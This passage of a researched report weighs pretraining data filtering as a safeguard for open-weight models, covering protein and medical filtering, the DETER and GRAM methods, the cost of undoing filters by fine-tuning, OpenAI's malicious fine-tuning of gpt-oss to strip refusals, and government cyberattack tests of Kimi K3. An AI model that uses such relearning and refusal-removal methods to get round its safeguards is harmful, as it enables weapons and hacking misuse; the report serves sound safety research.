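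The team tried four filters. The strictest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the database. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the database. The strictest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but at 650 million parameters it had only 1.6 times the effect on viral loss (0.161 nats against 0.102). A narrow filter can thus achieve much of the effect of a strict one, although the narrow filter's effect was mostly limited to the virus families it removed.

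Filtering had more effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, scores for predicting the effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 for models trained on unfiltered data and by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. On non-viral proteins, both groups improved about equally.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the strictest filter, matching the unfiltered model's loss took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. (An exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations.) The largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU, and cost $47 to $79. An attacker interested only in the viruses of greatest concern could use less compute. At 650 million parameters, restoring performance on those viruses took roughly a third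 of the compute needed for full recovery.

The same team estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100, but that is the price of the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran. O'Brien reports that the filtered models were still well below the unfiltered one when that attack ended, so full recovery would cost more.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

A developer who filters normally throws the removed text away. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used it to make relearning harder. They removed the most medical documents, which held 20% of the tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical of the removed documents, in the opposite direction. Leaving out some details of how the software scales each step, the two kinds are:

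Ordinary step: w ← w − η × (gradient of the loss on the kept text)

Suppression step: w ← w + c × η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

The weights are w, the learning rate η sets the size of each step, and c sets the strength of the suppression. An ordinary step makes the text it trains on more probable, and a suppression step makes medical text less probable.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

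| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | DETER | DETER relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 times |

A 20-fold gain is impressive, especially since the largest model's loss on general text rose by only 0.01. Its performance on biology questions fell more, and somewhat further than with filtering alone. The advantage also lasted after the losses matched. In a longer attack, the larger DETER models remained worse at medical questions than models with only document filtering.

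In absolute terms, the protection is still tiny. The 0.10 million tokens that undid document filtering are about as much text as one book, and the 2.09 million that undid DETER are perhaps 15 to 20 books. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so at the GPU speed assumed in the protein study, undoing document filtering would take about two seconds and undoing DETER about 40 seconds. Larger models would take longer, but Glarou and Jaggi have not shown that the 20-fold gain holds for them or for subjects other than medicine.

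The timing of the suppression seems to matter. In the table, unlearning after pretraining added little to filtering. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, had similar trouble at Reflection, the developer of Beam. They tried to remove harmless skills and facts from finished models with up to 8 billion parameters. In five runs, they removed much of a model's ability to program in Perl without much damage to its other skills. After training on eight examples, all five models regained at least half of what they had lost. Proud and Fram conclude that a developer can only hope to make recovery harder, not prevent it.

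### Whether protection grows with scale

Whether filtering is easier or harder to undo in larger models depends on the measure. In the DETER experiments, undoing document filtering took about a quarter fewer tokens in the largest model than in the smallest. Each model had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had seen nine times as much text. As a share of pretraining, the tokens needed therefore fell about 12-fold. But each token takes nine times as much computation in the largest model, so the total computation needed rose about 7-fold.

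Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while the protein team found that they needed a larger share. The results may differ because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining tokens, so the share could fall even if the number needed to recover rose. The protein team gave every model the same 315 billion tokens, so the share rose whenever the number needed did.

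Even for proteins, that increase is clear only up to 650 million parameters. From 650 million to 3 billion, total computation rose by a factor of between three and six, and computation per token rose about fourfold, so the number of tokens may have risen or fallen.

Computation is the most relevant measure of protection because attackers have to pay for it, and by that measure filtering protects larger models better. How much better is uncertain. For a model 100 times as large as the 3-billion-parameter protein model, recovery would cost up to about $8,000 if the number of tokens needed stays the same, or up to about $800,000 if it grows in proportion to model size. Hardly anyone with a serious plan would be deterred by $8,000, but most people would be deterred by $800,000. Both estimates are long extrapolations from small models.

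There is also some reason to expect the tokens needed to fall. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld single skills from models and let them learn everything else. One was responding to check in chess. As the models got better at the rest of the game, they fell further behind ordinary models on this skill, but they needed less data to catch up. Once they received the missing examples, they learned the skill with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model would need. (The figure is 3.1% to 7.5% if it includes the steps that restarted training.)

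To test whether the models were just fast learners, Marosi and Antal also taught them an arbitrary rule that was equally hard for a new model to learn. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn it as to learn the real rule about check. They had evidently already learned much of what they needed about check from games and positions that did not teach it directly. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with very little text about the programming language Rust regained the language in a similar way.

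### Whether data is the real obstacle

If computing is cheap, an attacker's main difficulty may be finding the right text, as O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025. They cited a cost of over $200,000 for building the WMDP datasets and tests, and inferred that good fine-tuning data might take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. Dangerous material might be even harder to put together, since WMDP is deliberately harmless.

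However, the $200,000 is a poor guide to what an attacker would spend. Li and colleagues gave it as the cost of developing an early version of the test, with 4,157 questions written by experts. An attacker needs text to train on rather than carefully checked exam questions. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 24,453 biology documents, largely existing papers. Finding and sorting such papers takes work, but probably much less than writing the test did.

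It is also unclear how much text an attacker needs. It may be a few books' worth, as in DETER, or more than the 300 million tokens in the longest *Deep Ignorance* attack. If Marosi and Antal are right, the amount will fall as models improve. One person can also collect the text and share it with others. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the text their filter removed.

The difficulty of obtaining the missing data differs between fields. It is minimal for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. It is probably greatest where the important knowledge is secret or, like many laboratory skills, has not been written down. But text that was never on the web would not have been in the training data anyway, so filtering isn't what kept it out of the model.

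O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how effort spent collecting data affects the results of training on it. Casper and colleagues also call it unclear whether data is a meaningful bottleneck, and note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An experiment could test this by giving several teams different budgets to collect their own text on a harmless subject withheld from a model, then measuring how much of the subject each team restores. Until someone runs it, the argument that collecting data is a serious obstacle is plausible but untested. The argument is also strongest for people who don't know the field, since they can't tell a good source from a bad one.

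### Agents that can look things up

An attacker may not need to retrain the model, because an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with tools) can search for the text that filtering removed.

By autumn 2026, O'Brien had abandoned his 2025 view that a model with search adds little beyond the search tool. That view applied to a chatbot that finds a passage and repeats it, but an agent also reads the sources, combines them, writes and runs programs, and corrects its own mistakes.

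The help he gets from agents when he programs is most relevant to hacking, where an agent can do nearly all the work on a computer. It is less relevant to biological weapons, because someone still has to handle the cultures and equipment. But agents could help with much of the planning and troubleshooting, so the 2025 view was too reassuring about biological weapons as well.

O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient to make open-weight models safe. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models improve, and he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company trained without cyberattack material, has made the issue more pressing. O'Brien also wishes *Deep Ignorance* had put more emphasis on the method's failures, which it did report, and less on its successes.

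He wants a model that can neither learn the dangerous subject nor reason about it when someone supplies the text. He thinks this will require new science because scaling up known methods won't be enough. He urges open-weight developers to invest heavily in tamper resistance now, partly because he values open models for outside safety research and fears that concern about dual-use abilities could threaten the future of such models.

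No published method comes close to that goal. DETER makes relearning harder, but Glarou and Jaggi did not test it with medical text in the prompt. Circuit breaking stops a model from using such text, but fine-tuning undoes it. A model that met the goal would also be of little use to virologists, because it couldn't reason about a virology paper.

Filtering may still hinder someone using an agent, because a model that never learned the subject may be bad at researching it. O'Brien's revision doesn't rule this out. Casper and colleagues want researchers to compare models with and without the knowledge on complex real-world tasks, giving both access to search. The difference in performance would show how much a filter still withholds from such a user.

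### Whether a capable model could work out what is missing

Some of Wei's readers suspect that, even without search, a capable enough model might rederive the missing knowledge from the science that the filter left in. A model trained without text about bombs would still learn chemistry and physics, so someone could avoid the word "bomb" and ask for a compact device that releases a lot of energy at once. Preventing this might require removing chemistry and physics too, or weakening the model's reasoning, and either would ruin the model for ordinary users.

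The worry has some basis in research, cited by Casper and colleagues, in which models inferred facts that no single training document stated. Defenders of filtering can reply that nobody has directly shown a large filtered model doing this with a whole dangerous subject.

The closest evidence comes from Marosi and Antal, and it is mixed. They trained some chess models only on games in which nobody gave check. When these models first met a check, they ranked the move actually played as the top legal reply in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. The models trained without checks had therefore learned a lot about good replies to check without seeing any examples.

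The chess models lacked the rule that a player must respond to check. In a related experiment, a model was given checks as input but was never trained on the replies. It put about half its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check. A model of chemical notation did worse, giving the right symbol a probability of 0.0004 where it should have closed a ring of atoms. Two training updates with the right examples raised that probability to 0.36.

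Getting better at everything else did not close the gap. For chess, Marosi and Antal found that a simple mixture predicts the odds of a legal reply to check, where odds are the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of an illegal one:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Early in training, a model that had practised on none of the check examples had odds about 13% as high as those of a model that had practised on all of them. In more advanced models, the figure was only about 1.4%. General progress made the missing skill easier to teach, but models still had to be taught it.

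In the protein study, models that had not seen a family of viruses learned little about it from other families. But fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same approach closed 33% of the gap. An attacker may therefore recover part of an ability with data that no filter would remove.

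All these models were small, and none could reason through a problem at length. A large model that can work on a question for hours might rederive much more, and Rathi and Radford warn that filters could become less effective again at sizes beyond those they tested. A convincing test would need:

- a pair of large reasoning models, identical except that one never trained on some harmless but demanding subject;
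- problems from that subject, phrased indirectly, with no search and no source text;
- increasing amounts of time to think, to see whether the filtered model catches up;
- a check for documents that the filter missed.

The last item matters because a model that learned the subject from a few leftover pages would look the same as one that had worked it out. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors makes a filter much less effective, so leaks could easily distort the result. Running the same test with search switched on would also provide the comparison that Casper and colleagues asked for.

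### Which attackers filtering affects

The effect of a filter on an open-weight model depends mostly on what the attacker already has.

| Attacker | Likely effect of filtering |
|---|---|
| Uses the model as downloaded and doesn't know what to search for | Stops them from getting the knowledge from this model, unless it can rederive it |
| Gives the model a search tool but knows little about the subject | Probably slows them, by an amount nobody has measured |
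| Can fine-tune a model but has to collect the right text | Delays them, perhaps by days or weeks |
| Has good sources and wants a capable assistant to work with them | Little effect |
| Has both the text and the skill to fine-tune | Almost no effect at the model sizes tested so far |
| Downloads a copy that someone else has retrained | No effect |

The value of r is an average over these people, weighted by how much harm each could do. Suppose the filter withholds half the capability from those in the first two rows and nothing from anyone else. For r to reach 0.16, those two groups would have to account for at least 32% of expected harm (0.16 / 0.5). That is believable for a newly released model if most of the danger comes from novices, but much less so if it comes mainly from small expert teams, or once a retrained copy is easy to find.

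## What legitimate users lose, and how it can be given back

Filtering withholds the same knowledge from attackers and legitimate users. In the illustrative formula, the loss to legitimate users is L × (1 − s), where L is the benefit they lose through filtering and s is the share of it that someone can restore. The worked example used an s of 0.5 for the hosted model and 0 for the open-weight one. A host can restore more because it can choose who gets the knowledge, but 0 is probably too low for open weights.

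### Who loses what

Most users would hardly notice a filter, but the WMDP questions show whose work it would affect. One that O'Brien and colleagues reproduce covers which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. This is basic knowledge for someone developing a gene therapy. Another covers a difficulty in building a genetic system for large viruses such as SARS-CoV-2, a tool that vaccine researchers use. Security engineers have a similar problem if a model can't write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), because a working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw matters and that a patch has fixed it.

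The loss to defenders matters less if they could not have used the knowledge quickly, though speed is only part of the question. In a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position on open-weight models, chief executive Dario Amodei worries that biology favours attackers, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence takes years even in the best case. If he is right, a filter that keeps virology from both sides takes less from defenders than from attackers. He regards this as a question for testing. The reasoning may not apply to software, which defenders can sometimes patch within days.

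General benchmarks are a poor way to find these losses. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology using only high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those topics overlap with WMDP. That was reasonable, since a good filter should lower scores there, but we can infer little about what virologists lose from the small losses they report. They also warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

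In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia with biology filtered out, then worked out how much computation a model trained on unfiltered data would need to do equally well. A narrow filter removed only articles classed as biology, and the loss in medicine, chemistry and environmental science was equivalent to 7% of the computation. A broad filter removed those subjects too, and the loss rose to 67%. Knowledge of culture, geography and history improved by the equivalent of 10% with the narrow filter and 15% with the broad one, because the filtered models spent more of their training on it. A developer who tested only general knowledge would therefore have concluded that the broad filter made the better model.

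More precise filters do less damage. The token filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to the medical text it removed, and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences.

A filtered model can also mislead people. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered chatbots described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A refusal would have been more useful, since the user would have known to look elsewhere. When the researchers trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model learned to do this without refusing ordinary requests more often, but the document-filtered one refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The models were small, but *Deep Ignorance* also used document filtering, so larger models are worth checking for this problem.

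### What classifiers cost the same people

A host that doesn't filter its training data still has to stop attackers, and its classifiers block some of the same scientists who would lose out from filtering, as Fable 5's do. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to make refusals and classifiers robust without making a model worse at harmless requests. Filtering a hosted model therefore deprives scientists only of help that the classifiers would have let through.

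An advantage of classifiers is that a developer can loosen them for one customer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system built on this, in which the model refuses borderline requests by default and users unlock categories of knowledge by verifying who they are. In its example, users need proof of identity to see gene-editing protocols and a biosafety certificate to see information about viral surface proteins. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes similar tiers for cybersecurity, so that defenders get stronger tools than the public.

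Loosening the classifier isn't enough with a filtered model, because the model lacks the specialist knowledge that legitimate users need, so the host also has to restore it.

### Three ways to put it back

In his reply to Wei, O'Brien suggested making two models from one base. The developer pretrains a model on filtered data and copies it. One copy gets the usual post-training and goes to the public, which he expects to be more than 99% of users. He thinks this copy could still be useful up to about the first year of a PhD. The developer trains the other copy on the text the filter removed, along with any other sensitive material, before post-training it, and only registered users such as biologists can access it.

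The developer is well placed to do this because its filter has already collected the text. Rathi and Radford suggest the same arrangement and expect the retraining to be fairly efficient for a developer, though still expensive for an attacker. But running a second large model for a small number of biologists could be wasteful. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that models may learn less from text added after pretraining than from text present throughout.

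O'Brien and colleagues describe a second option in a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*. A filtered model can still use hazardous text in its prompt, so a host could keep a database of dual-use material and let the model search it only for trusted users. The host doesn't need to retrain the model, and it can log every search and close one person's access without affecting anyone else.

Nobody seems to have tested this with working scientists. In the open-book test, the prompt contained the answer, but a researcher with a new problem may need a model that has learned the whole field. The database would also conflict with circuit breaking, which stops a model from using hazardous text no matter who provides it.

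The third option is to let the model learn the dangerous subject in a part of the network that the developer can remove. Shilov and colleagues tried an early version called selective gradient masking. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology, and only that part could learn from articles labelled as biology. Deleting that part removed the model's knowledge of biology at least as thoroughly as filtering did. Retraining the model to its original level in biology took 350 steps, the same as after the broad filter, compared with 50 after an unlearning method.

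In that experiment, the version meant for trusted users knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation, even though it kept the biology part. Settings that confined the knowledge less strictly raised that to 70%, but deleting the biology part then removed somewhat less of the knowledge.

### How GRAM works

AE Studio, a consulting company that also does AI safety research, developed a later version with Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call it gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. A gradient is the calculation that determines how training changes each weight, and GRAM controls which weights it reaches:

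1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each dual-use subject. Each group is a module.
2. On general text, the main network learns as usual. Some of the time, the software also switches on a random module, so that general performance doesn't come to depend on which modules are present.
3. On virology text, the main network and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from the result, while the general weights are frozen some or all of the time.
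4. After training, the developer keeps or deletes each module.

The output of a layer is a simple sum:

output = main network + m₁ × module 1 + m₂ × module 2 + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. A biosecurity laboratory could have only the virology module on, a security company could have only the hacking module on, and the public could have both off.

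In the main experiment, the general weights were frozen only about half the time when the model read dual-use text, although Anthropic's summary for general readers describes them as frozen every time. Freezing them more often isolates a subject better, but the model then learns it less well. Shilov and colleagues ran into the same trade-off.

### What the tests found

Roland and colleagues score each model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it reached the same prediction error. A score of 1 means the model matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matches the ordinary model halfway through training. Their first test used children's stories on 48 topics, four of which stood in for dual-use subjects. The table also includes two versions of O'Brien's idea. One retrains a full copy of the filtered model for each topic, and the other trains a small add-on,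 called a LoRA adapter, without changing the filtered model.

| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, one model per configuration | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Full copies, retrained | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

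The retrained copies are encouraging for O'Brien's proposal, because they did slightly better on the restored topics than a model trained on everything from the start. Their general score was weaker partly because the experiment had a fixed budget, so training the copies meant cutting general training. Scores on the removed topics are still about 0.7 or higher, probably because children's stories are much alike.

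The second, more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language. GRAM and LoRA adapters both came close to matching filtering in what the models kept and lost. They used a fifth of the training computation because filtering needed five separate runs.

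GRAM did better than adapters in two variations of the experiment. In the first, Roland and colleagues switched on every module at once, and performance held steady, whereas several adapters together interfered with one another. In the second, which is more important for safety, they hid the labels on half the training data, as if a classifier had missed them. GRAM then scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. This is probably because once a module specialises in virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module too, so deleting it also removes much of what the classifier missed. With filtering, the missed text trains the whole model. However, the missing labels were random, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the advantage holds when a classifier keeps missing the same kind of document.

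In a third test, with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, whether the method was GRAM, adapters or filtering. They still had more knowledge of those subjects than the smaller models did. The team trained the two largest sizes only once each.

Larger models also resisted retraining better, but the test overstates this advantage. The attacker had about 0.5 million tokens per subject regardless of model size. That was roughly 22% of the text the smallest model would have seen on the subject in training, but only about 0.2% for the largest. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used nearly 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect a better-supplied one to recover at least part of the knowledge.

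The GRAM experiments measured only prediction error, on models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so it is unclear whether the separation would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic isn't sure it will ever use GRAM in a Claude model.

### How much a host could restore

In the worked example, filtering the hosted model prevented 2.4 units of harm, and L, the loss to legitimate users, was 8. Filtering is therefore worthwhile only if the host restores more than 70% of that loss (s > 0.7).

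Good technology alone won't achieve that, because s also depends on who gets vetted. Suppose that vetted users account for 80% of the lost benefit and recover 90% of their share. Then s is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, just enough. If they account for only half the lost benefit, s is 0.45, and the benefit lost to filtering outweighs the harm it prevents. Students, independent researchers and scientists at little-known institutions are the most likely to be left out. A host that wants a high s may need to work as hard on its application process as on its modules.

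Restoring knowledge also restores some of the risk. A dishonest customer may pass the checks, and a thief would target the full model rather than the public one. O'Brien's two models may be easier to protect than GRAM's single model, because the developer can keep the specialist copy on a few well-guarded servers. With GRAM, a developer who serves every configuration from one model has to keep the modules on every server that runs it.

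### Publishing the remedy publishes the hazard

None of the three methods works the same way once the weights are public. If the developer publishes the specialist model, the virology module or the database, attackers can download it too. The developer can delete such modules before release, but the public then gets something much like a filtered model, with the same gaps for virologists.

Removable modules may still help open-weight developers. Anthropic's statement calls them a promising way to make open models safer, and AE Studio promotes open models with the dangerous modules removed in its newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*. The newsletter says the removal withstood attempts to reverse it, but omits how little text the attackers had.

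The most practical benefit may be that one training run produces both a stripped model to publish and a full one to host. Specialists who pass a check could use the hosted model, which would raise s above 0 for the release as a whole. But they would lose much of what makes open models attractive, such as being able to keep confidential data on their own machines. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that such schemes may also need to include the companies that run open models for customers. Those companies could check users, but they can't stop anyone from running a downloaded copy.

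### Whether institutions can relearn what attackers can't

A laboratory with the weights can also train the missing knowledge back in by itself. So can an attacker, and it is tempting to conclude that a filter either stops both or stops neither. The formula gives a more interesting answer. If both groups recover the same share of what the filter removed, then 1 − s equals r, the share still withheld from attackers, and the net value for open weights (where q is 1) becomes:

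r × (H × k − L)

With the example's numbers, this is 0.2 × (50 − 8) = +8.4, compared with +2 when legitimate users recover nothing. Even a weak filter is worthwhile if it hinders everyone equally and the harm at stake is larger than the benefit. Filtering works badly for open weights when attackers retrain the model and most legitimate users don't.

Unlike most attackers, large institutions have journal subscriptions, unpublished data, and staff who can judge sources, and they can openly buy computing and ask for help. These advantages hardly matter for protein models, because the sequences are public and retraining cost under $80. They matter more where the useful text is scattered or unpublished.

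A developer could widen the gap between legitimate users and attackers by giving the removed text to vetted institutions. One precedent is the set of dual-use papers that Li and colleagues compiled, which O'Brien and colleagues note is available only to researchers who register. Such a collection could leak, and a determined attacker could find much of it anyway.

Many legitimate users, such as hospital doctors and graduate students, are unlikely to fine-tune a large model, even for a few hundred dollars, while a small group planning an attack may be willing to spend months on it. Making relearning harder would not necessarily help, because a cost of $800,000, the high estimate for a very large model, would stop most university laboratories as well as most attackers. A laboratory that does restore the knowledge has to keep the resulting model private, because attackers could use a published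 copy.

Hosting therefore reduces both the need for filtering and the loss it causes legitimate users. If modules and good vetting raised s to 0.9 in the original example, that loss would fall from 4 to 0.8 for the hosted model, and filtering it would be worth 2.4 − 0.8 = +1.6. Wei's objection that broad filtering takes too much from scientists is strongest when a developer can offer only one fixed model, whereas a host can offer several. So far, though, the evidence that modules work comes only from small models.

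## What open-weight developers have filtered, and whether one filtered release matters

Two developers have removed hazardous material from the training data of large open-weight models and published test results. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in August 2025, and the Chinese company Moonshot for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Both models kept most of the hazardous ability that their developers measured. The releases also raise the question of what one developer's filter can achieve while similar models are available for download.

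### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Before deciding whether to release the finished model, it tried to make it as dangerous as possible, a process that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls malicious fine-tuning. The assumed attacker had technical skill, good data and millions of dollars for computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

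The team trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, mainly using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable.

For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, using public and internal question sets that included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to find hidden text.

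They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, also without its refusals. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with web access.

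Other open-weight models scored nearly as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Kimi K2 matched it on practical laboratory know-how, and three of these models were within the margin of error on long-form questions about biological threats. gpt-oss was clearly ahead only on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could get from them.

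Training the model for hacking barely improved its performance. Without hints, both it and o3 failed every simulated network attack. Most failures came from managing time poorly, using tools clumsily and giving up too early, rather than a lack of security knowledge. That was a limit of 2025 models, and open-weight models have since overcome much of it.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in biology or hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The test was thorough by the standards of open releases, but it measured how dangerous the whole model could become, so it doesn't show how much the filter had reduced the danger.

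### What the filter did for gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues looked for an effect of the biology cuts by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar scores in mathematics and science. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology once they had removed refusals from both models. It did not, and they concluded that the cuts had no substantial effect. Casper and colleagues also treat the effect as negligible.

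However, this comparison mainly tests the halving of the biology datasets. o4-mini's training data may have gone through the CBRN filters too, in which case the comparison does not measure their effect. The two models may also differ in other ways that affect biology scores. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, because a fact that appears in many documents will still appear in half of them.

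Even with the filter, gpt-oss-120b scored far above human experts on WMDP's biology questions, which suggests that the model kept most dual-use biology knowledge. It may still have lost narrower weapons knowledge that was deliberately left out of WMDP. If so, OpenAI's filter was more like the narrow one that disappointed Anthropic than the broad one in *Deep Ignorance*.

Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on additional biology text. They didn't test this, and they list restoring the filtered documents as one way an attacker might get better results than they did. If there is little to gain, the most likely reason is that the filter withheld little, which wouldn't show that the model resists tampering.

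### What Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Before the weights came out, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking ability through Moonshot's service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the strongest models achieved it on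 about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way through.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks, whereas the testers had to switch off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's lack of skill did limit it, but that limit disappears as soon as a developer trains a more skilled model.

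In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that K3 was also substantially more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models. The model kept track of what it had done and recovered from failed approaches.

K3 may be weak at writing exploits partly because of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's outputs, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such distillation may explain the results. Fable's safeguards block many answers about hacking, so a model trained on its outputs would have few such answers to learn from. This explanation is speculative and rests on an allegation.

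### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later, Moonshot found that further training had made K3's successor much better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security tasks in reinforcement learning and security-related text in the mid-training data, which is used between the main pretraining run and the later stages. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept general coding tasks.

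It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The table combines Maier's results with those in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

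| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages fit a test with 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If there were only 21, the model completed two fewer tasks after the removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

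Even taken at face value, the effect is small next to the progress between the two versions. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points in the 99 days between the two launches. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about 17%, which is equivalent to a delay of roughly 16 days at a steady pace of improvement. This comparison may be slightly unfair to Moonshot, since scores near the top of a test leave little room for differences to show. The same 9.5 points doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

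The removal withheld about 10% of the capability (9.5 / 90.5) before anyone had tried to undo it. That is already below the 16% that the share withheld from attackers (r) had to reach in the worked example, but the example assumed a broad filter that harmed legitimate users a lot. Moonshot's removal left general coding tasks in place, so it probably harmed them much less, and a smaller benefit may justify it.

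### Why this isn't a test of filtering from the start

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so Moonshot started from a model that had already been pretrained. If K3's pretraining data included ordinary programming text from the web, it probably also included descriptions of software flaws, security patches and example exploits. Removing security material from the post-training data gives the model less practice with that knowledge but doesn't erase it.

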